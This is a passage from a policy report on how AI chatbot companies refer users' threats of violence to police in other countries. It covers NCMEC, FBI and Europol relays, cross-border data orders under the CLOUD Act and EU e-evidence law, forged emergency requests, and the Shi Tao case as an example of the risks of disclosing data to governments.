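1.1 million / 21.2 million ≈ 0.05

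If none of Amazon's reports pointed to a country, they could account for up to half of the reports that NCMEC couldn't link to one. About 182,000 other reports involved people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images.

More than half of the reports from xAI, Invoke AI and Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, also lacked enough information to identify a jurisdiction. NCMEC said reports from Amazon and xAI improved significantly in early 2026, but did not mention the other two companies.

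OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that companies report the times of events, any lawful clues to location, and technical details such as port numbers. It also recommends that they mark cases of imminent harm, combine reports about the same person, and include enough of a chat to make its meaning clear.

Most of this advice would also suit threats of violence. But OpenAI's example of a jurisdiction indicator is whether a case is inside or outside the United States, which is not enough to route a report to the police in Brazil. A form for threats should have separate fields for the likely country of the user and of the victim, with the evidence for each.

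### What went wrong, and what has changed

Grossman and colleagues interviewed 66 people, including police officers, lawyers, and staff at NCMEC and online companies. They concluded that the CyberTipline was enormously valuable and led to the rescue of children, but that the police often couldn't tell which reports were urgent. For example, an officer might receive two reports that each describe a man who uploaded one image. Investigating the first might lead nowhere, while investigating the second might reveal that the man is still abusing a child, but the officer couldn't tell from the reports which to investigate first.

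Companies often left out important information, and many reports concerned memes that people had shared as a joke or in outrage. Estimates of the share of reports that led to an arrest in the United States ranged from 5% to 7.6%. An arrest isn't the only useful outcome, though. A task force officer estimated that 3.8% of his state's reports in 2022 led to the rescue of a child or to help for a child facing sextortion.

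The problems were worse abroad. An aid worker said of one African country, "The tap is turned on and the handle has been removed." Some police there lacked good computers or fuel for their cars. In Mexico, a small federal team had to process the 717,468 reports the country received in 2023. Mexican judges often refused to admit the reports as evidence because companies had volunteered them without a court order, so officers sometimes had to request information they already had. Belgium received about 15,000 reports in 2021, and only 40% contained material illegal under Belgian law.

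Companies also generally wrote the reports in English. NCMEC was reluctant to translate them automatically because a mistake could mislead an investigator, but officers who couldn't read English were already pasting passages into online translators.

Some of this has since improved. *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) describes changes in the hundred days after the study. The most important was a new federal law, the REPORT Act.

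| Problem in the Stanford study | What has changed |
|---|---|
| Companies had to keep reported material for only 90 days | They must now keep it for a year, and may keep it longer to combat child exploitation |
| Cloud companies feared legal liability if they worked with NCMEC | The REPORT Act deals with some of these concerns |
| Companies left out important information | An industry group has published a free guide, but over 10% of reports in 2025 still lacked a location |
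| NCMEC classed only 49% of companies' reports in 2022 as actionable | In 2025 it classed about four-fifths as actionable, though it may have counted differently |
| Police received the text of reports in English | NCMEC's tool has menus and field names in the same eight languages as before |

The four-fifths figure comes from 18.8 million actionable reports and 4.5 million others. These add up to more than the 21.3 million reports NCMEC received, probably because it counts a report once for each country that receives it.

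The total has also fallen, from 36.2 million in 2023. This doesn't necessarily mean there is less abuse, since a company that combines ten reports about one user into one lowers the total without finding fewer images.

### The FBI as a relay

American companies already report threats of violence to the FBI, which passes them on. In May 2026 the FBI sent a report from OpenAI to the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida. It was about Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst who had repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. ABC Color's *Condenan a un hombre en Florida que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato* (2026) quotes the sheriff's sworn statement, which refers to an emergency warning from OpenAI and adds that Zhou was tracking the woman's schedule.

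The FBI contacted the sheriff's office six days before the arrest and supplied two months of Zhou's messages, according to NDTV's *Ex-Goldman Sachs Analyst Told ChatGPT He Wanted To Kill His Ex-Girlfriend*. Deputies checked on the woman, who had been too afraid to report him. She had kept screenshots of threats he had sent her, so the deputies could compare them with what he had told the chatbot. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans To Murder* dates the arrest to 29 May.

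Zhou pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill and unlawful use of a communications device. The judge gave him eight years of probation without entering a conviction. His lawyer said Zhou had never owned the guns he described to ChatGPT. As in the Brazilian farmer's case, the police received Zhou's messages without the chatbot's replies, according to IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'*.

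In this case, a national agency did what a relay should do. OpenAI only had to contact the FBI, which found the right local force. Deputies could then speak to a woman whom OpenAI might not have been able to find.

The case is less reassuring about speed. The six days count only from when the FBI contacted the sheriff, and NDTV does not report when OpenAI contacted the FBI. In one message, Zhou wrote that he would kill the woman by the end of the month. If he wrote it in May, the deputies arrested him two days before his deadline.

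The FBI can also pass reports abroad through its legal attachés, agents who work from American embassies. They can't arrest anyone in the host country, so they have to ask the local police to act. In the South Korean case, the police searched the man's home eight days after he threatened Anthropic, which would have been too late if he had meant to attack the next morning.

### Other international channels

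Several other networks connect police forces across borders. They differ a great deal in whether a company can use them.

| Channel | Can a company report directly? | Countries | What is known about speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC | Yes, about child sexual exploitation | Police in 170 countries and territories | It escalates urgent reports |
| FBI and its offices abroad | Yes, to the FBI in the United States | Most of the world, with the host country's cooperation | Six days from the FBI's tip to the arrest in Florida; eight from threat to search in South Korea |
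| Europol | Yes | EU members, with Denmark under a separate agreement | No fixed limit in hours |
| INTERPOL's national bureaus | Generally no; the police have to send the message | 196 members | Bureaus can exchange messages day and night, but each decides how quickly to act |
| Budapest Convention's 24/7 network | No; it connects governments | More than 80 | The treaty requires "immediate assistance" but sets no limit in hours |
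| UN cybercrime convention's 24/7 network | No; it will connect governments | None yet | Untested |

Europol comes closest to being a public body that relays reports of threats to the right country. Since 2022, its governing regulation has let it accept personal data directly from companies and use the data to identify the member states concerned. It then forwards the case to their national units. But Europol can't order a local force to act, and under the Digital Services Act, telling Europol satisfies a company's duty to report only when the company can't identify the state concerned.

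INTERPOL reaches more countries. Each member has a national central bureau, usually part of its police, which exchanges messages with other bureaus over a secure network. A company in San Francisco would normally have to persuade American police to send its report this way, so INTERPOL can carry a national relay's reports abroad but can't easily replace the relay. Some governments have also misused INTERPOL to pursue their opponents.

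The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires each party to keep a contact point available 24 hours a day. More than 80 countries had joined by June 2026, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. The network of contact points covers electronic evidence of any crime as well as cybercrime, so it could help authorities investigate a murder plan typed into a chatbot.

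Governments mainly use the network to ask each other for help, but Article 26 of the treaty also lets a country volunteer information from its own investigations. If a company told the French police about the man in Marseille who had paid for a killing in São Paulo, the police could warn Brazil, which is also a party. The treaty doesn't require them to do so.

The UN convention provides for a similar network, whose tasks include supplying electronic data to avert an emergency. Once the convention is in force, the network could help most with countries that have not joined the Budapest Convention, but a company will still have to go through a government to use it.

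### What would a relay for threats add?

A permanent relay could do several things that a single company finds difficult. It could employ people who speak the receiving officers' languages and know which office answers on a Saturday night. The police would learn to recognize its number, so they would have less reason to suspect a hoax.

A relay might also link reports from different companies. If one company bans a man for planning an attack and he continues on another company's chatbot, neither company may see the whole plan, but a relay that received both reports could combine them. This would require a central database of people whom companies had reported for things they typed, many of whom would have meant no harm. The relay would need strict limits on how long it kept these records and who could search them.

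The number of reports should be manageable at first. NCMEC identified more than 53,000 urgent reports in 2025, or about 145 a day. OpenAI's 200 or so referrals in a quarter come to just over two a day, so even if ten companies each sent that many, a fairly small staff could read every one. If companies began to report every reasonable suspicion, as European law may require, the relay would face NCMEC's problem of finding a few urgent cases among a great many others. Threats are also harder to sort than images, because software can recognise a known abuse image but can't reliably tell a plan from an outburst.

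Screening could reduce the burden on the police, but only if the relay discarded some reports. Grossman and colleagues describe a "hot potato" dynamic, in which companies report doubtful material to avoid legal trouble and NCMEC passes it on because nobody wants to be responsible for overlooking a child in danger. A relay for threats would face the same pressure once someone whose case it had closed committed a murder.

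Delay is a more serious objection. Each extra organisation has to read the report, understand it and find someone else to take it. A threat for tonight, like the one from the man in Geneva, can't wait for that, so the company should call the emergency centre itself and tell the relay afterwards. A relay would be much more useful in a case like the one in Bangkok, where the man's attack is still days away.

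A single body can also fail everywhere at once, through a technical fault, a cyberattack or a loss of funding. NCMEC received roughly 68% of its $58 million revenue in 2022 from government contracts and grants, according to Grossman and colleagues. A host government could cut the body's budget, tell it to put domestic cases first, or stop it from sending reports to a country the government had quarrelled with. Even without a quarrel, foreign victims depend on the priorities of an organisation accountable to another country's voters.

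Laws in other countries can also reduce the number of reports a relay receives. When European privacy rules stopped companies from voluntarily scanning for abuse images in December 2020, NCMEC saw reports about EU countries fall by about 58%. An exemption later allowed scanning to resume. It lapsed in April 2026, and in July the Council of the EU announced that it would return until April 2028. NCMEC campaigns for such scanning, so it has an interest in stressing the fall, but the episode shows that a relay moved to a country with more favorable laws would still be affected by the laws where users live.

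### Where could it be based?

American companies would generally be unable to send conversations about a planned murder to an independent relay in Geneva unless Congress added an exception to the Stored Communications Act. Companies can send the contents of a user's messages to NCMEC, a private organisation, because the Act has a separate exception for reports to it. Neither that exception nor the one for emergencies would cover the relay.

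NCMEC is a possible choice because it already has the contacts and the software. But its police contacts often specialise in crimes against children, and it would need new legal authority and new staff. Handling threats between adults could also distract it from children who need help.

The current proposals don't settle this question. OpenAI's recommendations on child protection would improve reports to NCMEC but would not create a system for relaying reports of other threats. The new regulator proposed in Canada's Bill C-34 would be quite different from an office that can forward reports of threats at any hour.

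A network of national desks would probably be easier to build than one world body. Each country would name an office that accepts reports from AI companies at any hour and can contact its counterparts abroad. An American company could lawfully send a conversation to a desk within the FBI, and a European subsidiary could report to one in Dublin. If one desk failed or its government refused to forward a warning, a company with offices elsewhere might still be able to report to another.

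Governments could start with the Budapest network's existing contact points. They would need to let companies report to these contact points, and agree how quickly the contact points should acknowledge a threat to someone's life and pass it on. They should also publish how long this takes in practice, because a company needs to know that to choose sensibly between reporting through a contact point and calling the authorities directly.

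## How do police in another country obtain the user's data?

A company's first alert usually contains only part of what the police need. They may still want the user's real name, home address, login records or the rest of the conversation. In the Brazilian farmer's case, the police had what he typed but not ChatGPT's replies, which might show whether he was planning a murder or ranting. A judge in Brazil generally can't force a company in San Francisco to hand over the missing material.

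Police can get data from a foreign company in four main ways.

| Route | Who makes the demand | Who checks it | Deadline | Main grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary emergency disclosure | A police officer | The company | None | The company may refuse for any reason |
| Order under an agreement with the United States | An authority in the partner country, such as a British judge | A judge or other independent body in that country | Set by that country's law, normally seven days for a British production order | The crime is not serious enough, or the target is American |
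| European production order | A judge for conversations, or a prosecutor for the user's identity | In many cases, an authority in the EU country that receives the order | Ten days, or eight hours in an emergency | Press freedom, fundamental rights, double jeopardy, no equivalent crime |
| Mutual legal assistance | Police or prosecutors, through their government | The other government, and often one of its judges | None; ten months on average | No equivalent crime, a political offence, too little evidence |

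### Asking the company in an emergency

In an *emergency disclosure*, a company hands over data without a court order because someone's life or physical safety is in danger. This can be the fastest route because police have to convince only the company.

OpenAI (2026) requires officers to apply through an online portal called Kodex, under a policy on government requests that took effect on 1 January 2026. Officers must identify themselves, describe the emergency and explain why they have no time to get a court order. They must also say what data they want and how it would prevent the harm. OpenAI then decides case by case and does not promise a response time.

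The Stored Communications Act's emergency exception for conversations covers only American authorities, so a company can't use it to send conversations to a foreign officer, whether or not the officer requested them. The officer may have to ask the FBI to make the request, or settle for account records such as a name and IP address.

Police shouldn't assume that a company will grant an emergency request. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. It complied with 62 of the 75 content requests (83%) that came with legal process. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Some of the nine unsuccessful emergency requests might have concerned people who had no account, or dangers that weren't imminent. An officer facing an emergency should start preparing a court order while waiting for the company's answer.

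### Microsoft's emails in Dublin

For years it was unclear whether a court order could compel a company to hand over data it stored abroad. In December 2013, American investigators obtained a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account in a drugs case. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which it stored in Dublin. It argued that an American warrant had no force in Ireland and that the government should ask the Irish authorities for help. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails using a computer in the United States, so nobody would have to search anything in Ireland.

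A federal appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but a month later Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act. The justices then dropped the case because the new law had settled it.

Under the CLOUD Act, a provider must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores the data. American police with a warrant can therefore obtain conversations stored on a server in Dublin if an American company controls them. If a separate Irish subsidiary holds the conversations, police access may depend on details such as whether the parent company's staff in San Francisco can open the files.

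The European Union has adopted much the same principle. Its new production orders apply "regardless of the location of the data", according to eucrim's *E-evidence Regulation and Directive Published*. American and European police should therefore first find out which company controls the conversation data. The server's location matters less, though local law can still make it harder for the company to comply.

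### Agreements with the United States

The CLOUD Act also allows the US government to sign agreements that lift the Stored Communications Act's ban for certain foreign orders. The partner country's authorities can then send an order directly to an American company, without the US government approving each one. The order must concern a serious crime and identify a specific person or account, and a judge or another independent authority in the partner country must be able to review it.

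Suppose British police want the chatbot conversations of the man from Leeds who threatened to kill his brother. A threat to kill carries up to ten years in prison in England, well above the three-year minimum in the British agreement. A British judge could order the American company to produce the conversations. If the company thought the order fell outside the agreement, it could raise its objection with the British authorities and then with the American ones, which can block the order.

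This would not work if the man were a US citizen, even if he lived in Leeds and had threatened someone there, because British orders are not allowed to target Americans. The police would have to use mutual legal assistance, which could take months. *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), a paper from DFRLab, a research unit of the Atlantic Council think tank, describes a workshop where one participant called the British agreement heavily used and highly valuable, but not the complete solution people had expected. According to DFRLab, limits such as this one had looked minor on paper but caused more trouble in practice.

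Few countries have such an agreement. The United Kingdom signed the first on 3 October 2019, according to eucrim's *E-Evidence*, and it took effect three years later. Australia's took effect in January 2024. Canada began negotiations in 2022, and they were still under way in June 2025.

The European Union's position is less clear. The European Commission's *E-evidence* page describes its negotiations with the United States as ongoing, while participants in DFRLab's May 2026 workshop called them frozen and said they had been well advanced before the American administration changed in 2025. Microsoft, which would benefit from an agreement, supported DFRLab's paper and sent representatives to the workshops, but the paper also cites separate research that found the talks had stalled. Both descriptions may be accurate, since neither side seems to have formally ended the negotiations.

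### European production orders

Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let authorities in one member state send an order directly to a company's office or legal representative in another. It applies in every member state except Denmark. A *production order* requires the company to hand over data within ten days, or within eight hours if there is an imminent threat to someone's life, physical integrity or safety.

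A prosecutor can approve an order for data that identifies the user, but an order for the user's conversations needs a judge's approval. In an emergency, the police can sometimes demand the identifying data first and get approval afterwards, if their national law allows this in similar domestic cases.

The regulation has an emergency deadline, but its use in preventing attacks is limited. According to the text published by the Council of the EU, authorities may issue these orders only for a specific offence "that has already taken place". The man in Marseille who has paid for a killing in São Paulo has probably already committed a crime, but a man who has told only a chatbot that he wants to kill his neighbour may not have.

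Even if the man's message is a criminal threat, the police may not be able to get the whole conversation. Orders for content generally require an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. In a country where the maximum for a threat is two years, the police could order the company to identify the user but not to produce what he wrote. Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence Package* explains that the regulation covers only data the company has already stored when it receives the order, so the police cannot use an order to follow what he types next.

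When a judge orders the production of a conversation, an authority in the state that receives the order usually gets a copy too. HaystackID's *The Eight-Hour Clock Starts Today*, a trade article written with some help from AI, lists four grounds on which that authority can refuse:

- legal immunities and privileges, or rules that protect press freedom and other expression;
- a manifest breach of fundamental rights;
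- double jeopardy, meaning that a court has already tried the person for the same act;
- lack of *dual criminality*, the condition that an act be a crime in both countries, although this doesn't apply to a list of serious offences.

The authority ordinarily has ten days to object, and the company waits for its answer before producing the data. In an emergency, the authority has 96 hours to object, but the company must produce the data within eight, so the police could have the user's conversation more than three days before anyone in Ireland objects to the order. That is reasonable when someone might die, but an objection made after the police have the conversation can't keep it private.

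A country does not have to notify any other state of its order if the offence took place on its territory and the suspect lives there. A French judge might therefore be able to order a company in Dublin to produce the Marseille man's conversations without any Irish authority checking the order. According to *E-Evidence Regulation in Force* (Loksa, 2026), the company can raise certain objections but generally has no independent remedy against the order. If it ignores the order, it could be fined up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover.

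### Do these orders reach chatbots?

The regulation probably covers the main consumer chatbots, although it doesn't mention them. It applies to services that let users communicate with each other, and to services that store or process data for users if storage is a "defining component" of the service. The Council of the EU gives cloud hosting, online marketplaces and gaming platforms as examples, and excludes services such as online legal advice, where storage is incidental.

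A person who uses a chatbot normally communicates only with the service, so the first test doesn't help much. The second is more promising because ChatGPT stores conversations and files for its users. That storage is also why it may count as a hosting service under the Digital Services Act. A company could again reply that storage is only a by-product. That argument is stronger for a temporary chat, but then there may be no data for the police to order.

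The law may also treat services run by the same company differently. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists a forum where developers talk to one another, which plainly meets the first test. An order about a threat on the forum would be easier to defend than one about a private chat with the model.

If the user wrote to a deployer's app, such as a counselling service, the police should normally send the order to the company that decides how the data is used, which will often be the deployer. The police can send it directly to the company that processes the data if they can't identify who decides how the data is used, or if contacting the deployer would harm the investigation.

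### The first months

Much of Europe wasn't ready when the regulation began to apply. HaystackID cites a law firm's count from late July, when 11 of the 27 member states had adopted the necessary national laws, six had drafts, and ten had published nothing. Without such a law, a company may be unable to register the office meant to receive the orders.

Ireland matters most, because many large technology companies have their European headquarters there. It passed its law on 15 July, just over a month before the start. Its justice minister expected more than 600 companies to receive orders in Ireland, and expected the orders to reach hundreds of thousands a year.

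Authorities had begun to issue orders by 25 September, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026), which gives no numbers and mentions no chatbot cases. Member states must report annual statistics to the Commission, but DFRLab points out that the required categories don't separately count refusals based on American law, so it will be hard to tell how often the new system fails with American companies.

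These refusals could be common because a European order doesn't lift the Stored Communications Act's ban on giving conversations to foreign authorities. Under Article 17 of the e-Evidence Regulation, a company facing this conflict can send a reasoned objection within ten days. It keeps the data but doesn't hand it over while the authority that issued the order reconsiders. If that authority still wants the data, a court in its country decides whether to uphold the order.

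The court first checks whether the foreign law forbids disclosure. If it does, the court weighs the two countries' interests, how closely each is connected to the case, and what would happen to the company if it complied (Council of the European Union, 2023). The court can still uphold the order, and the company would then have to break one of the two laws. Most of DFRLab's participants thought this procedure would do little to resolve the conflict. In an urgent case, it could also make police wait weeks for data otherwise due within eight hours.

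### Mutual legal assistance

The slowest route is also the most widely available. In *mutual legal assistance*, one state formally asks another to obtain evidence for it, usually under a treaty. If Brazilian police want a conversation from an American company, the request typically goes through these steps:

1. Brazilian prosecutors write the request, have it translated and send it to Brazil's central authority for such cases.
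2. That authority sends it to the US Department of Justice, which may ask for more information.
3. An American prosecutor asks a judge for a warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that the conversation contains evidence of a crime.
4. The company gives the data to the American authorities, who check it and send it to Brazil.

Mutual legal assistance takes ten months on average, according to a European Commission figure quoted by HaystackID. The European Investigation Order, a faster version that many EU states use among themselves, can take up to 120 days. Both are too slow to be much use in stopping an attack planned for the next few days.

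The delay comes partly from safeguards. An American judge has to see evidence, and the United States can refuse to help prosecute speech that its own constitution protects. This matters for threats typed to a chatbot, because a criminal threat in one country may be lawful venting in another. Courts are also more likely to accept evidence that police obtained through a lawful request, so mutual legal assistance can still help at a trial long after the danger has passed.

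The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe adopted on 17 November 2021, would create a faster process. In an emergency, one country's 24-hour contact point could ask another's for immediate help in getting stored data from a company, without a formal request for legal assistance. The protocol would also let authorities ask a foreign company directly for a user's name and address, and seek enforcement if the company didn't reply within 30 days.

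The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect. In April 2022 the Council of the EU authorised member states to sign it, but only Serbia and Japan had ratified it by the end of 2023. Police should check the current list of ratifications before relying on the protocol. It would help them get data from American companies only if the United States ratified it too.

### Four users of ChatGPT

The route police must take to a ChatGPT user's conversations depends on where the user lives. Under OpenAI's policy, OpenAI Ireland provides ChatGPT to people who live in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) or Switzerland, and OpenAI's American company provides it to most others. If the people in the earlier examples had all used ChatGPT, the police would have had to take quite different routes.

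| User | OpenAI company | Who wants the conversation | Likely route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man in Marseille | Irish | French police | European production order, if ChatGPT is covered |
| Man in Marseille | Irish | Brazilian police | Mutual legal assistance from Ireland |
| Man from Leeds | American | British police | Order under the UK–US agreement, unless he is American |
| Man in Geneva | Irish | Swiss police | Mutual legal assistance from Ireland |
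| Farmer in Brazil | American | Brazilian police | Mutual legal assistance from the United States |

Brazilian police should send their request to Dublin, though they might reasonably think of OpenAI as an American company and send it to Washington. Swiss police must deal with the same Irish company as French police, but they can't use European orders because Switzerland isn't in the EU. The man from Leeds remains a customer of the American company when he travels to Bangkok or Lisbon, because the policy depends on where a user lives.

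OpenAI may sometimes accept a foreign order directly, if a local company would have to obey it and complying would be consistent with applicable law and international human rights. This is most likely to help police get account records, since American law still restricts the disclosure of conversations. Under OpenAI's policy, which took effect before European production orders did, most authorities outside Ireland go through government channels, but OpenAI can't insist on this when a valid European order covers the service.

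Police should first ask OpenAI to preserve the data. The company will keep it for 90 days, and for another 90 if they ask again. An average request for mutual legal assistance takes about ten months, so it would finish about four months after OpenAI no longer had to keep the data.

OpenAI tells users about a government demand before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids this. It may delay this notice in an emergency if telling the user could endanger someone. No AI company in Cheon and colleagues' study promised to tell users when it refers them to the police. A user might therefore learn that the police had asked for his conversations without ever learning that the company had reported him first.

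### How many requests, and from where?

The number of requests has grown quickly, from a low base.

| Company and period | Requests for account data | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

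The number of requests for account data that OpenAI received rose almost elevenfold in 18 months. Anthropic received seven requests to preserve data and 22 other requests, and it provided data in response to nine of those 22. The totals cover all kinds of investigation, so they don't show how many requests concerned threats of violence.

Neither company breaks these totals down by country. The closest thing to a regional figure comes from OpenAI's Irish company, which received no orders from EU member states under the Digital Services Act in 2025. European police could still have requested data under other laws, and OpenAI would have counted those requests in its worldwide totals. Google and Meta have published counts of government requests by country for years, so the chatbot companies could presumably do the same. A breakdown would show whether police outside the United States get data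 or mostly give up.

### Forged emergency requests

Emergency disclosure is fast because no court is involved, and criminals have exploited this. In March 2022, Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers in 2021. The hackers had sent forged emergency requests, and had used hacked police email accounts to make such requests look real. In November 2024, the FBI warned companies that criminals were still using stolen American and foreign government accounts to send fake emergency requests.

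A forged request to a chatbot company could do even more harm. A violent man might use one to obtain the new address of the wife who left him and everything she told the chatbot about him.

Checking that an email comes from a police domain doesn't help if a criminal controls a real officer's account. A portal such as Kodex is safer because the company can verify officers before an emergency, but someone could also steal a portal login. The EU is building a secure system to carry its production orders, but authorities may use other channels in some emergencies, so a forger could claim an emergency to explain why they aren't using the secure system.

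The best quick check is to phone the police force and ask a supervisor or duty desk to confirm the officer and the case. The company should use a number it already has or finds independently, never one from the request. The call might take ten minutes. Meanwhile, staff can preserve the data, find the account and check whether the request makes sense. For example, a small-town force asking about someone on another continent should have a good explanation, and an officer in Spain who cites American law probably copied the wording from another request.

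If the call doesn't confirm who is asking but the danger seems real, the company can contact the national police through a channel it trusts and send the data to them. It can also start by releasing only the data needed to help, such as the phone number of someone who has taken an overdose, and hold back the conversation until it has confirmed who is asking.

Police requests that follow a company's own referral should be easier to verify, because the company already knows which force it alerted and which officer took the case. It can also give that officer a reference number to quote later. Someone who had broken into the officer's email could read the number, so staff should still call back before they release a conversation. Telling the user afterwards, once it is safe, is another check, because the user may be the first to notice that there is no real investigation.

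## When would alerting a government put someone in danger?

A company can confirm that a request comes from real police and still put someone in danger by answering it. In April 2004, the Beijing State Security Bureau emailed Yahoo's Chinese office to ask about the owner of an email account. Yahoo's staff asked for a formal order, had lawyers check it, and then handed over the data. A court later sentenced the account's owner, a journalist named Shi Tao, to ten years in prison.

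Yahoo was obeying an order, but a company that alerts a government on its own initiative could do similar harm.

### What Yahoo disclosed about Shi Tao

Shi worked for a newspaper in Changsha, in southern China. Before the fifteenth anniversary of the 1989 pro-democracy protests, the authorities issued a secret memo warning the media not to contradict official policy. On 20 April 2004, Shi emailed his notes on the memo to an organisation in New York.

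Two days later the Beijing State Security Bureau delivered its order by hand. The *Notice of Evidence Collection* (2004) demanded the account's registration details, login times and IP addresses, and relevant emails since 22 February. It described the suspected offence as illegally providing state secrets to foreign entities, but did not name Shi or mention that the suspect was a journalist.

In *The Disclosure of Email Subscriber's Personal Data by Email Service Provider*, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, Woo (2007), identified the parts of Yahoo involved. The American parent owned a Hong Kong company, which owned the Chinese website and ran it through a subsidiary in Beijing. Lawyers in Beijing, who reported to the parent's legal department, decided that the order was valid. Customer-care staff retrieved the data from servers in China, and the lawyers stamped the documents with the Hong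 Kong company's seal. Yahoo gave the Bureau registration details, login records and some emails.

Woo relied heavily on Yahoo's account of these events. The company did not give him the order or the data, because its lawyers in China had advised that they might themselves be state secrets.

Shi had registered under another name, so Yahoo did not know his. But the court used Yahoo's information to connect the email to a telephone line at his newspaper, as a US government commission on China reported after the trial (CECC, *Yahoo! Cited in Court Decision as Providing Evidence in Shi Tao*, 2005). The Committee to Protect Journalists says this is how the government learned who he was (CPJ, 2008). That may be right, but the court also had his written confession, and Yahoo never found out whether investigators already suspected him.

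Woo concluded that Chinese law had compelled the disclosure, so Hong Kong's privacy law did not apply. The two experts he consulted on Chinese law agreed that Yahoo had to provide evidence but disagreed about whether refusing would have counted as obstruction, which carried up to three years in prison.

Yahoo's general counsel, Michael Callahan, told the US Congress in 2006 that the company had known nothing about the nature of the investigation. He admitted in *Testimony of Michael J. Callahan* (2007) that the order had mentioned state secrets, but said he had not known this when he first testified. He maintained that these words did not reveal a political case, and said he could not ask employees in China to risk their own freedom by resisting a lawful demand.

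He had a point about the employees, but the words "state secrets" should have worried Yahoo's lawyers. The Dui Hua Foundation's *Police Document Sheds Additional Light on Shi Tao Case* (2007) says that China had often used such charges to punish dissent, and that police had already obtained Yahoo users' data in three other dissidents' cases. One was Wang Xiaoning, who was sentenced to ten years in 2003. According to the Dui Hua Foundation's *More Evidence Emerges on Yahoo's Role in Chinese Internet Cases*, he had emailed political writings to hundreds of people. The Los Angeles Times' *Chinese secrecy laws often snare the unsuspecting* reports that many of China's secrecy rules were themselves classified. An outsider could therefore learn very little from the name of the offence about what the suspect had done.

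Shi and Wang sued Yahoo in the United States, and the company settled in November 2007. Shi left prison on 23 August 2013, fifteen months early, according to CPJ's *Release of Chinese journalist Shi Tao was long overdue* (2013).

### The Global Network Initiative

Shi's imprisonment led human-rights groups to demand that internet companies do more to protect their users. In October 2008, after two years of negotiations, Yahoo, Google and Microsoft launched the Global Network Initiative (GNI) with investors, academics and some of these groups. The GNI sets rules for companies facing government demands for censorship or personal data.

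Under the Global Network Initiative's *Implementation Guidelines*, companies ask officials for a signed, written statement of the legal basis for a demand. The companies interpret demands narrowly, for example by disclosing data only about users in the requesting country. If a demand seems unlawful or conflicts with human rights, they may seek help from international bodies or challenge it in court. Independent assessors review each company every two years, but the individual reports stay confidential.

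The commitment to challenge governments is weaker than it sounds. EDRi's *Internet giants gather for freedom of speech* says companies committed to opposing demands even when these comply with local law, but the guidelines say that challenging every such demand is neither practical nor desirable. One early critic, quoted by Information Today, complained that the principles too often used "should" where they could have used "will".

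Yahoo's lawyers had already followed part of this procedure by insisting on a formal order and checking its legal basis. Further legal checks would probably not have helped Shi. The guidelines also ask companies to assess the risks to users before they enter a country or store data there, which might have helped more. Yahoo was in a weak position because it had staff, servers and a business in China. An AI company with none of these could have refused the order, or at least made the Bureau go through the US government.

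GNI wrote its guidelines for government demands. A company making a referral has no demand to narrow or challenge, and it chooses the recipient and the contents itself. It can still follow the guidelines' requirements that a senior manager approve sensitive disclosures and that the company keep records of them.

OpenAI's policy on government requests has a similar limitation. It requires legal orders to be consistent with international human rights but does not repeat this condition for emergency requests. A government that could not get a critic's conversations with a court order might therefore make an emergency request that falsely describes him as a bomber.

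### Four ways a report can cause harm

Some governments punish things that should not be crimes. Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 allows life imprisonment for same-sex acts, and death in some cases. In Pakistan, insulting the Prophet Muhammad can be punished by death. An AI company that reports only threats to life is unlikely to report a user for being gay, but its reviewers can mistake political speech for a threat of violence. For example, a user who writes "We will bring down the regime on Friday" might be planning a bombing or a march.

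Other reports concern real crimes that carry grossly excessive punishments. In April 2005, Australian police told Indonesian police about a group of Australians who planned to carry heroin out of Bali. Indonesia arrested nine people and in 2015 executed two of them by firing squad. Australia had abolished the death penalty decades earlier. Its police could have waited and arrested the couriers when they flew home.

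A company that learns of a murder plan can't wait like that. An early report may even help the user, because someone the police stop before he kills anyone has usually committed a less serious crime, but that benefit matters little if the police torture suspects.

A report can also reveal where someone is hiding. A woman who has fled her family and lives secretly in Berlin might tell a chatbot that her brother, still in their home country, has sworn to find and kill her. If the company alerts police in that country, it may reveal that she is in Berlin, and one of the officers may know the family. The same could happen to a witness or a political exile.

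Officials may use a report for something other than preventing an attack. A man who threatens his neighbour may also have told the chatbot about his boyfriend, his church or his donations to an opposition party. Once the police have the transcript, they may become more interested in those details than in the threat.

Leaving out irrelevant messages greatly reduces the danger of such misuse. It gives less protection to someone who faces torture or execution for the threat itself, because the police need to know about the threat.

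### Governments that pursue people abroad

*Transnational repression* means that a government acts across borders to silence or punish people, usually exiles and critics. It makes referrals harder because a company can't assume that a user who has left a country is safe from its government.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described a ChatGPT account that the company linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on what he or she called "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and more than 100 tactics. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, called the operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*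 (2026).

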